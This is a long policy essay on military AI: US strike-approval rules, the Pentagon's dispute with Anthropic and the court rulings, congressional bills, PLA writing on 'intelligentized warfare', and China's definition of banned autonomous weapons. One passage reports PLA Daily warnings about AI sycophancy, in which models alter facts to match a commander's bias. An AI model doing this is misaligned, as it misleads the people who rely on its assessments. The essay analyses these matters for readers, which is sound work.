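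Suppose a strike would damage an apartment block with 2,000 square metres of floor space. If analysts assume three people per 100 square metres at night and expect the blast to kill a quarter of those inside, they would estimate 60 occupants and 15 deaths. By day they might assume one person per 100 square metres, which gives 20 occupants and 5 deaths. With a threshold of 10 deaths, only the night strike would go to a more senior officer. Software that estimates how many people are in a building can therefore affect who makes the decision, even if it never recommends a target.

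During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any strike that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The *New York Times* reported that year that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all were approved.

The thresholds change from one campaign to the next, and the Pentagon does not publish the current ones. Administrations also change how senior an official must be to approve a strike. In 2022 President Biden generally required presidential approval for targets outside recognised war zones. Hegseth reportedly relaxed this rule in early 2025, giving commanders more freedom to order strikes themselves, and neither change needed a vote in Congress.

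The law of war is harder to change. It forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The 2023 edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says such rules impose obligations on people, not weapons. An officer cannot pass this duty to a machine, but can meet it before launch by reasonably judging that the weapon's attacks will be lawful where it is being sent.

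### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

All of these rules come from the government or from international law. In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a supplier could add its own limits.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the largely undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions, which were purely contractual.

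In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in all its contracts for AI services. When he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology.

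Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei said they might prove critical to national defence but that the most advanced AI was not yet reliable enough to power them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). He also accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

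The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It also argued that military policy or law already covered the restrictions, as Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported. It objected mainly to a company having a say. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict, says humans make final calls*.

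The claim that existing rules already covered the restriction on autonomous weapons is weak. Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve such weapons, so "all lawful uses" would have allowed Claude to select targets in an approved one, which Anthropic's terms prohibited. The Pentagon's argument about authority is stronger, because elected leaders, unlike a company, answer to voters for how the country fights. The military can also avoid a supplier's limit by switching to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

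The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so two courts heard the dispute. On 27 August the district court in San Francisco ruled that the first designation was illegal. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company due process. The court noted that the Pentagon could still choose another AI supplier.

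The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to use Claude created a national security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In San Francisco, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and no one disputed that Anthropic had no back door into deployed copies. The two findings are partly compatible, because a company that cannot reach a deployed model still trains the next version.

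The separate statutes have caused some confusion. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the Washington court had undone an earlier injunction from San Francisco by refusing to suspend the designation it was reviewing. But the injunction concerned the other designation, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. After the September ruling, the Pentagon could continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Anthropic said then that it was considering further review.

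In both cases, the courts ruled on how the government may treat a supplier. They did not settle whether the military may use AI in a fully autonomous weapon, so the limits on such weapons remained those in Pentagon policy and the law of war.

Nine months after Trump cut Anthropic off, Bessent reported the understanding's second clause, which overlaps with one of the two restrictions the company had refused to drop. The administration's positions are consistent if it mainly cared about who sets the limit. A company's contract would have put the limit partly outside the president's control, but an oral understanding lets Trump decide what "major" means.

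### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress could set a limit that neither a supplier nor a defense secretary could remove, but so far it has mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons. LawAI, a legal research group, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defense act for fiscal 2026. One requires a standard framework for assessing AI models, and another creates a committee of senior officials to write policy on advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service was therefore a little too broad when it wrote in April that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability. But many of the provisions promote faster adoption, and the two on assessment and policy leave the Pentagon to work out the rules.

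The proposals for fiscal 2027 go further, especially in the Senate. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, compared the versions the two armed services committees approved in June. The Senate version would write into law the directive's review process and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

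The Senate text makes these phrases somewhat more concrete. People must be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system must give its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. A strict reading would rule out the munition that hunts for launchers beyond radio contact, which the current directive allows after senior review. On a looser reading, designers must build in these functions, but commanders need not have them available throughout a mission.

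The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The committee's Republican majority accepted this approach, so the committee is not seeking less autonomy overall. The bill would ban AI from applying lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment, but the Pentagon already interprets that phrase as compatible with weapons that select their own targets, so the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) overstates the ban.

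Enforcement would depend partly on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to check that the systems work against enemies who adapt. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate text would also create a database of failures and near misses.

Senator Adam Schiff's proposed *HALO Act* would require individuals to be accountable for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, rank or recommend targets or courses of action. This would include some weapons for which a person makes the final choice. But as worded, the requirement covers weapon systems, so it might not apply to a separate planning program.

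The House committee's less detailed version directs the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the content to the department. The committee approved it on 5 June, the same day Trump separately ordered an update. As Liang describes them, neither version changes who may start an operation, except for a Senate provision on nuclear launches.

The full House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before for the same reason. By 3 December Congress still had not enacted a bill. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said the defence bill was far enough along to pass if leaders could attach it to other legislation, and they were considering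 a package that would also keep the government open after 11 December. Negotiators had not released the text, so it was unclear which provisions on autonomy would survive. The House committee's approach would still let a future defence secretary rewrite the standard for human judgment and notify Congress afterwards, while the Senate committee's would require a new law to remove it.

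## What does the PLA mean by intelligentized warfare, and what does it leave to commanders?

Directive 3000.09 is public, and so is the argument in Congress over its wording. China does not appear to have published anything similar for its officers, so most of the public evidence comes from Party plans, a textbook and articles by Chinese officers and military academics. Many of these texts concern "intelligentized warfare", the PLA's term for war in which AI is used throughout sensing, command and weapons. The officers and academics usually write that a human commander will keep the final decision. They are less clear about what will be left for the commander to decide once machines act faster than people can follow.

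### Three stages of modernization

In 2020 Xi summed up the PLA's modernization as "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026). The study, written for the US research organisation RAND, covers more than 100 articles from publications linked to the PLA. Mechanization means acquiring modern weapons that match those of other major militaries in number and quality. Informatization means connecting those weapons and drawing data from them. Intelligentization means using AI to manage that data, automate weapons and speed up decisions.

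For an artillery brigade, mechanization would mean mounting rocket launchers on trucks. Informatization would link the launchers to drones and radars, so a distant commander could watch the drones' video. Intelligentization would add software that recognises targets in that video, chooses a launcher for each one and, if the commander has allowed it, gives the order to fire.

The PLA is pursuing all three stages at once and is still early in the third. *国防支出首提“智能化”* (Guo, 2026), published in the Party-run newspaper *Global Times*, reports that in March 2026 a military spokesman listed intelligentization among the defence budget's priorities for the first time. The military commentator Zhang Junshe told Guo that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization and made important progress on informatization, but had only just started on intelligentization. Much PLA writing on the subject therefore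 describes a force that PLA writers would like to have.

Official policy on intelligentization is brief. China's 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", but also that the PLA had not yet finished mechanizing. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee adopted proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, calling for faster, combined development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization.

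The next deadline is 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary. The Party set a goal for that year in 2020 but has not published a test for whether the PLA has met it. US officials have said that Xi told the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by then, which is different from deciding to invade. Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, writes in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) that the PLA is to be basically modern by 2035 and "world-class" by the middle of the century. These goals set a direction and a timetable but don't specify which decisions a machine may make.

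The *Science of Military Strategy*, which the PLA's National Defense University published in 2020, covers intelligentized warfare in much more detail. Mayer (2025) argued in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the book made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict and codified AI and autonomy as essential to China's strategic outlook. "Codified" is too strong if it suggests a legal rule, because the book is a textbook for officers.

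The PLA has binding rules for operations. The Central Military Commission put a trial "outline" for joint operations into force in November 2020, and state media announced it without publishing the text.

| Text | Who issued it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defence white paper, 2019 | China's government | Official policy, written for the public |
| Proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan | Party Central Committee | Official policy, without operational rules |
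| Joint operations outline, 2020 | Central Military Commission | Binding on the PLA, text secret |
| *Science of Military Strategy*, 2020 | National Defense University | Teaching text |
| Articles in *PLA Daily* and military journals | Individual authors, with editors' approval | Not binding |

Articles in *PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's official newspaper, carry more weight than ordinary newspaper opinion pieces. Nothing appears there without institutional authorisation, according to Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. A US Air Force think tank that translated a 2025 *PLA Daily* article on air warfare described it as having "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", The Washington Times (2026) reported. But *PLA Daily* contributors sometimes disagree with each other, so a single article is better evidence of what the institution allows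 officers to argue than of what it has decided.

### What officers want from AI

Five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, *PLA Daily* printed *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (Zhang and Meng, 2026), a long article on how AI will change the way commanders understand a battle. It does not mention the two presidents' understanding on military AI. Zhang and Meng write that commanders once had to piece together a picture from a few incomplete reports, but now have too much information. Commanders therefore need software to discard most of what the sensors collect, judge how reliable and recent the rest is, and keep the picture up to date. Zhang and Meng also expect algorithms to search intercepted communications for the habits of enemy commanders.

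On planning, Zhang and Meng advise commanders to stop looking for the best plan, because it keeps changing as the enemy moves. Software should quickly list the options and estimate the odds and drawbacks of each, and the commander should choose the most adaptable. Suppose the software puts the chance of an enemy landing at 60% on one beach, 30% on a second and 10% on a third. They would want the commander to distribute forces with all three probabilities in mind, whereas a commander relying on a single prediction might send nearly everyone to the first beach.

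This only works if the probabilities are roughly right, and a commander has few ways to check them during a battle. PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) warns that technology has not removed uncertainty from AI-assisted command but embedded it, less visibly, in every link of the chain. A figure of 60% may rest on a scout's brief glimpse, without the "I think I saw" that would have made the doubt obvious in the scout's own report.

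Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, seems to want more automation. In *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal, Zhu proposed using algorithms to create optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, according to the Ukrainian news report *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Sizov, 2026). This could mean letting software give orders, or only letting it prepare them faster. A second article in the same issue, by researchers from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology, more cautiously proposed algorithms that help commanders process information and develop plans.

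The attack itself gets the most attention. Wang and colleagues found that between January 2024 and July 2025, *PLA Daily* printed one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen kill chains, some of them by officers in operational units. The contributors wanted AI to pass data between the services, coordinate groups of machines and shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. Major General Zeng Haiqing, of the Henan Provincial Military District, wrote that intelligent combat systems could make "instant kills" possible.

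### How faster decisions are supposed to win

PLA writers often describe combat as a race between two sides to complete a decision cycle. They borrow the idea from John Boyd, a US Air Force officer who divided the cycle into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The slower side is always responding to a situation that has already changed.

A 2021 article in PLA Daily put the cycle at about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, drones over Nagorno-Karabakh were finding and striking targets almost simultaneously. These figures probably don't all measure the same thing. Three days is roughly how long planners in 1991 needed to prepare a day of air raids across a whole country, whereas a drone that spots and hits one vehicle is doing a much smaller job. But the cycle has shortened for small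 mobile targets, and this matters because if a rocket launcher fires and drives away after 15 minutes, an army with a 19-minute cycle will miss it and one with a 10-minute cycle can hit it.

This is also why speed puts pressure on human approval. Suppose an army takes 10 minutes to find and strike a launcher, including two minutes for an officer to decide whether to approve the strike. Approval takes a fifth of the time, and the army can save time more easily elsewhere. If software then cuts the other eight minutes to one, approval takes two of the remaining three minutes, and removing it becomes the obvious way to go faster.

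### What PLA authors reserve for people

PLA writing usually divides the work between humans and machines. In January 2025 *PLA Daily* endorsed a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", as DT Next reported. Machines would analyse data and suggest actions, and people would make the final decisions. Zhang and Meng similarly assign the qualitative to the human brain and the quantitative to the machine. They leave strategic judgment, the weighing of values and creative thinking to people. On 3 December 2026, *PLA Daily*'s *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战*, an article on the skills commanders need to deal with algorithms, again called human wisdom irreplaceable in wartime decisions and assigned "ultimate responsibility" to people.

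Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, measured how common this position is by searching *PLA Daily* for phrases that give a human commander responsibility or the final say over AI. The number of articles with such phrases rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, mainly because the newspaper wrote more about AI and command. Articles linking the two roughly tripled over the same period. Still, the editors kept printing these phrases as their enthusiasm for AI grew, which suggests a settled institutional position.

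One of several reasons PLA authors give for keeping people in charge is that machines lack originality. The 2025 article argued that AI works within limits set by its algorithms, while a human commander can adapt and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). The PLA scholar Wang Ronghui likewise credits humans with the initiative and creativity needed to win, as Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) reports. This argument gets weaker as AI improves. Zhang and Meng already expect software to propose plans a commander has never considered, including some that contradict the commander's instincts.

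A second reason is that AI can mislead the people who use it. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that *PLA Daily* has called for action against models that alter facts to match their users' biases. A general who believes an enemy is about to retreat might ask such a model for an assessment and receive a well-written version of the same belief. This is a good reason not to trust the model, but keeping the general in charge would not solve the problem, because the error comes from both the general's bias and the model's agreement with it.

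There is also an ideological reason. Mao Zedong taught that people, not things, decide wars, and a 2023 PLA Daily article on "people's war" repeats the principle. This makes it awkward for a Chinese officer to write that machines will replace soldiers. But Mao was explaining how a poorly armed force with popular support could defeat a better-armed one, so the principle doesn't settle whether a person must approve a missile launch.

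The argument from responsibility is the strongest, because it does not depend on what machines can do. In the articles Lim studied, authors argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. A court martial can try an officer, but punishing a program would be pointless. The US *Law of War Manual* similarly places legal duties on people, not weapons. But the argument does not settle when the responsible person has to decide, since an officer can be responsible for a strike chosen by a machine the officer launched hours earlier.

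"Humans plan and AI executes" has the same gap. The munition that searches for launchers fits this slogan, because a person plans its mission and the munition executes it by choosing which launcher to hit. But it does not leave "final decisions" to humans if those include the decision to strike each target. PLA authors rarely specify which level of decision they mean. If human decisions about the mission are enough, their standard is close to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can also exercise before launch.

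### The case for a smaller human role

Some Chinese authors expect machines to take over more decisions. In 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the army's command college in Nanjing, predicted that combat would become too fast for the human brain and that people would have to hand most decisions to intelligent machines. Iida (2022), a Japanese specialist on the PLA, found that Chinese writers on intelligentized warfare assumed that AI and human officers would share command, each making up for the other's limits. They also expected unmanned systems to do most of the fighting while people withdrew from the front.

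A week before the Shenzhen meeting, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng described a similar path in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (2026), a *PLA Daily* article on China Military Online about how combat forces will evolve. They expect people to move from in the loop to on the loop, and eventually perhaps out of it. The human would change from an operator into a designer of rules and a "final arbiter".

Sheng and his co-authors say a traditional command structure, which passes information up and orders down, is too slow. They propose that before the battle, commanders write the rules of engagement, the limits of each unit's authority and the ways units will cooperate. Large numbers of "micro-decision centres" would then sense, judge, decide and act on their own within those rules. Zhang and Meng say that if an enemy destroyed a command post in this kind of network, the remaining soldiers, drones and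 command posts could keep a basic decision cycle going.

A person outside the loop can't be the final arbiter of an individual strike. People could be "final arbiters" only in the sense that they set the rules before the fighting and judge the results afterwards, or step in when something goes badly wrong. That would meet the loosest reading of Bessent's first clause, because someone would have been involved. It would not meet his second clause if the network's decisions added up to a major action. For example, many small decisions to fire, each within the rules, could turn a skirmish into a battle that no commander chose to start.

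Sheng and colleagues recognize this danger and write that the more autonomous a force becomes, the more it needs human rules and supervision. They propose testing a system's stability before the PLA puts it into use, adding human checkpoints to the decision chain, and referring a decision to a person whenever the system's confidence is low. The last proposal is practical, but it depends on the system's confidence being low when it might be wrong, so it would not catch a program that identifies a school bus as a missile truck with 95% confidence.

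Their article also warns that highly autonomous offensive weapons could lower the threshold for conflict and make miscalculation more likely. Wang and colleagues, whose review of PLA writing ended in July 2025, found that PLA authors paid little attention to escalation or to AI acting beyond human control. The article shows that officers can raise these concerns in the official newspaper, though one article is not enough to show that the PLA as a whole has changed its view.

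### Who commands the PLA

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, and the Party's methods of control affect how much PLA officers can delegate. China's constitution gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission overall responsibility for the commission's work. Since 2017 the Party's constitution has also included this "chairman responsibility system", under which Xi personally decides all major military questions. The National People's Congress formally decides on war and peace, but China invaded Vietnam in 1979 without declaring war, and in practice Xi would decide whether to launch a major operation.

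Below Xi, the Party shares authority between two people. In larger units, a political commissar serves alongside the commander at the same level, and the two usually lead the unit's Party committee, which decides important matters collectively. The commissar is responsible for political loyalty, discipline and morale, but as a committee leader also has a say in military decisions. A Chinese ship with a missile 90 seconds away cannot wait for a committee to meet, but PLA rules let the leading officers act in an emergency and report to the committee afterwards.

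Formally, this arrangement involves more people in important decisions than the American one does. But PLA writers seldom use it to argue for human control of AI. In Lim's collection of articles, arguments about commanders and the battlefield outnumbered arguments about Party control by well over 20 to one. That may partly be because officers writing in the Party's military newspaper see no need to say that the Party is in charge.

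The PLA also has a long-standing problem with delegation. For about a decade, its own publications have carried complaints about the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Officers who have to refer everything upwards don't get much practice at any of these. Better communications can make the problem worse by letting a general watch a platoon on a screen and correct it. *辩证看待精确指挥，探讨其内涵特点与实践路径* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), an article on the limits of "precise command", warns senior commanders against interfering too much and suppressing their subordinates' initiative.

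In October, PLA Daily's *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* (2026), on "flexible command", recommended adjusting subordinates' authority as circumstances change, but only on the premise of "centralized, unified command". The Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* also says the PLA wants front-line commanders to plan for themselves how to achieve their superiors' objectives. Under this approach, the centre grants commanders their independence and can withdraw it.

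### Would a controlling Party trust machines or officers?

The Party is reluctant to delegate to its own officers, but that does not mean it would never delegate to software. Xi does have reasons to keep the big decisions. A program's mistake could start a war he did not choose. The engineers who write and update the software would gain influence over the use of force, and an enemy might corrupt the software. The Party also needs someone to hold responsible when something goes wrong.

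But distrust of officers can also make machines more attractive. Software has no faction, career or relatives, and it applies the same rules in every unit. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its Joint Staff Department. By August only Xi and one career discipline officer remained of the commission's seven members, according to Lim. The Central Committee has met since then and could have filled the vacancies. Lim thinks the same distrust led to both the purges and the turn to AI, and cites a *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul. They used thousands of Chinese procurement requests to argue that the leadership may want AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Wang and colleagues also think this use of AI is worth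 watching.

The evidence about motive is thin. Procurement requests show what the PLA wants to buy but not why, and a planning program could help a weak commander without replacing one. Lim found almost no support in *PLA Daily* for substituting AI for commanders. This isn't strong evidence against the theory, because the Central Military Commission's newspaper could hardly report that the commission's chairman trusts AI more than his generals. Sizov reports that Xi called for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI in July 2026, but Xi might have done so even if he trusted his officers completely.

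Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different levels of command. Centralization keeps decisions at the top but does not particularly protect the human role further down. The scheme that Sheng and colleagues describe would suit a centralizing leader, because Beijing would write the rules, the machines would follow them, and a captain or colonel whose judgment Beijing doubts would have less to decide. So the Party's system is a good reason to expect that a person, probably Xi, will decide whether to start a major operation, but a poor reason to expect that an officer will approve each strike.

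AI could also strengthen central control without removing people from decisions. If software gave Beijing a live picture of every unit, senior commanders could approve more actions themselves instead of leaving them to officers on the spot. The people making the decisions would then be further from the fighting and more dependent on what the software showed them. Zhu and Cai's warning about interference suggests that some officers already see this as a risk.

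False reporting may limit automation near the top of the command chain more than near the bottom. Lim argues that frightened officers send false reports upwards, and that planning software trained on those reports will absorb the errors. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". If a brigade reports that 90 of its 100 launchers work when only 60 do, a program that plans an attack around 90 will leave the brigade 30 short. Software that recognises tanks in drone footage doesn't use readiness reports, so it would mostly avoid this problem. Since 2018 *PLA Daily* has printed some 340 articles linking AI to data quality, but Lim found none that connected bad data to the political pressure on officers. Officers may not have noticed the connection, or they may know that they can't publish it.

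### Is there a Chinese version of Directive 3000.09?

As of early December 2026, China does not appear to have published a PLA rule on autonomous weapons. In June, Xiao and colleagues published a comparison of US and Chinese restraints on military AI, in which Qi described the US Directive 3000.09. For China, he cited position papers and initiatives that ask other governments to keep military AI under human control, but he did not mention any internal PLA rule on autonomous weapons. Qi was arguing that China takes the risks seriously, so he would have had good reason to cite a public rule if he knew of one.

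*PLA Daily* offered a further hint in November, when Sheng and colleagues were still writing that the PLA should establish a way of verifying intelligent systems throughout their life, with common standards for stability and a human checkpoint in the decision chain. A Chinese directive would include these measures. Sheng and colleagues may be proposing new rules, or encouraging officers to follow existing rules that the article cannot quote. PLA articles often use the same language for both.

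The PLA very likely has some internal requirements. The Central Military Commission issued general regulations on testing military equipment in 2022, and an autonomous weapon would presumably have to pass those tests. China is also a party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined. Its Article 36 requires China to determine whether a new weapon would break international law, but China has published little about how it carries out these reviews. Neither the testing rules nor Article 36 specifies how much a person must decide once a weapon is in use.

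Because the text of any such rule is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the PLA's standard is looser or stricter than the Pentagon's. The PLA could require an officer to approve every target, which would go well beyond the American directive, or it could let each commander decide. The articles in *PLA Daily* are consistent with either. Any order from Xi to carry out the Shenzhen understanding could also be secret.

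## Which autonomous weapons does China say it opposes?

The PLA's internal rules on autonomous weapons are secret, but Chinese diplomats have publicly described which ones they would ban, mostly in Geneva. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. China says it could support a ban on one kind of autonomous weapon, but it defines that kind so narrowly that few weapons, and perhaps none that any army wants, would qualify.

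### The five-feature test

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) gives the most detailed account of the country's position. It proposes sorting autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which countries would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. It lists five basic features of an unacceptable weapon. China used much the same list in 2018 to define lethal autonomous weapons in general.

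A swarm of 40 small armed drones shows how the test works. An officer draws a square on a map and orders the drones to attack any rocket launcher of a certain model inside it. The drones divide up the search and choose their own targets. An operator can send a recall command that makes them break off and fly home.

| Feature | Meaning in the 2022 paper | Does the swarm have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive charge, and the means, to kill | Yes |
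| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Doubtful, because an operator can recall the drones |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop the weapon once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, if the drones can tell launchers from other vehicles |
| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, if the software stays fixed during the mission |

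The swarm has one of the five characteristics and arguably a second. China proposed a ban only on weapons "with all of the five characteristics", so the swarm would remain legal under that proposal. Like the single munition that hunts for launchers, it would need senior review under Directive 3000.09 before the Pentagon could field it.

Without the recall command, the swarm would have three of the five features. To fall under the ban, it would also have to attack whatever it met and teach itself abilities its designers did not expect. An army would have little use for such a weapon, since it might attack the army's own soldiers.

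The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the fourth feature alone is enough to make an attack illegal. A treaty based on all five features would therefore add little to the rules on using weapons, although it could also stop countries from building or storing weapons that have all five. China suggested as a model the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but not other military lasers.

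The paper says the features of an unacceptable weapon are "not limited to" these five. If a weapon must have every feature on the list to be banned, each addition narrows the ban rather than widening it. China acknowledged that the test was unfinished and encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

China presented the features "as a package" at the 2022 talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners. Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality, which could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons. In its paper, China had argued that the convention was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons and that moving away from lethality would make the discussion less objective.

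Acceptable weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy", but they must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the law of war. The swarm is under human control while its radio works. If an enemy jams the signal for ten minutes of an hour-long mission, nobody can suspend the drones during that time. They would then no longer be clearly acceptable, but they would still lack some features of an unacceptable weapon, and the paper does not explain how to treat weapons in between. The designers could program the drones to go home whenever they lost contact, but an enemy could then stop the attack with a jammer.

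### The case for tiers

China's main argument for sorting weapons into tiers is that autonomy is more dangerous at some steps of the kill chain than at others. The 2022 paper gives the example of a reconnaissance drone, which raises no humanitarian concern however independently it flies. China warned that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences and their peaceful use of the same technology. It also wanted the talks to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons that attack equipment from those that attack people.

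These are reasonable distinctions, and the Pentagon makes some of them too. Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed systems and exempts some defensive weapons from senior review. The idea of tiers is also popular. When the expert talks resumed in August 2026, Brazil spoke for 39 countries, including France and Germany, in favour of banning some systems and regulating the rest, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Neither China nor the United States was among the 39.

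Countries disagree about where the ban should stop and how strict the second tier should be. Brazil's group wanted concrete common measures to preserve human judgment and control. China's paper lets each country choose its own measures "based on their own national situation", so a government that wanted to field the swarm would write its own rules for it.

Critics think China drew the line to protect its own programmes. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that requiring all five features excludes many autonomous systems, including many that China is developing. He found that the Chinese position fits a human "on the loop", who supervises the weapon and can intervene, better than one who approves each target. He also warned that responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon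 is highly but not fully autonomous.

Researchers writing in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics* called the threshold in China's definition extremely high, but the Chinese delegates they interviewed did not consider the definition narrow. The delegates expected that rapid technical progress could soon make weapons with no human involvement possible, according to an extract in *China's position on autonomous weapons*.

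The definition by itself is weak evidence of motive, because the delegates may sincerely fear a future weapon and also be content to leave today's weapons unrestricted. But it would permit even the network of "micro-decision centres" that Sheng and his co-authors proposed in *PLA Daily*, provided commanders could suspend it. The delegates' defence would be more convincing if China had offered firm limits for the second tier, where nearly all real weapons would fall.

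### Treaty talks and UN votes

China's position has changed little since December 2021, when its arms control ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on military AI to the convention's members. Li opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported. The paper urged countries to keep weapons under human control and make sure people could suspend them at any time. The five-feature test followed eight months later.

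On 27 November 2025 China's government published a white paper on arms control, its first in two decades. It discusses military AI alongside outer space and cyberspace, and again calls for restraint and human control. Like the 2019 defence white paper, it states official policy but sets no rules for PLA officers. China's *Working paper* (2025), dated the same day and addressed to the convention's members, states that military AI should comply with international law and "strive to minimize collateral casualties". It does not repeat the five features or propose another definition.

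China also supports negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). Countries would first have to agree on what they were regulating and how far the rules should reach. China prefers to negotiate under the convention, where decisions require consensus and any member can block a result. It could therefore support a treaty in principle for many years without having to accept one.

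The United States opposes a new treaty more openly. It argues that existing law is sufficient, as ThePrint reported in March 2026.

The two countries have also voted differently at the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on weapons are not binding. When the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on its first resolution about autonomous weapons in November 2023, the United States voted for it and China abstained. In November 2025 the committee approved a resolution that called for completing the elements of a possible agreement. It passed with 156 votes in favour, but the United States, now under Trump, voted against it along with Russia, and China abstained again, according to the Lieber Institute. In autumn 2026, 163 states backed another resolution, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported.

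### A broader definition in Geneva

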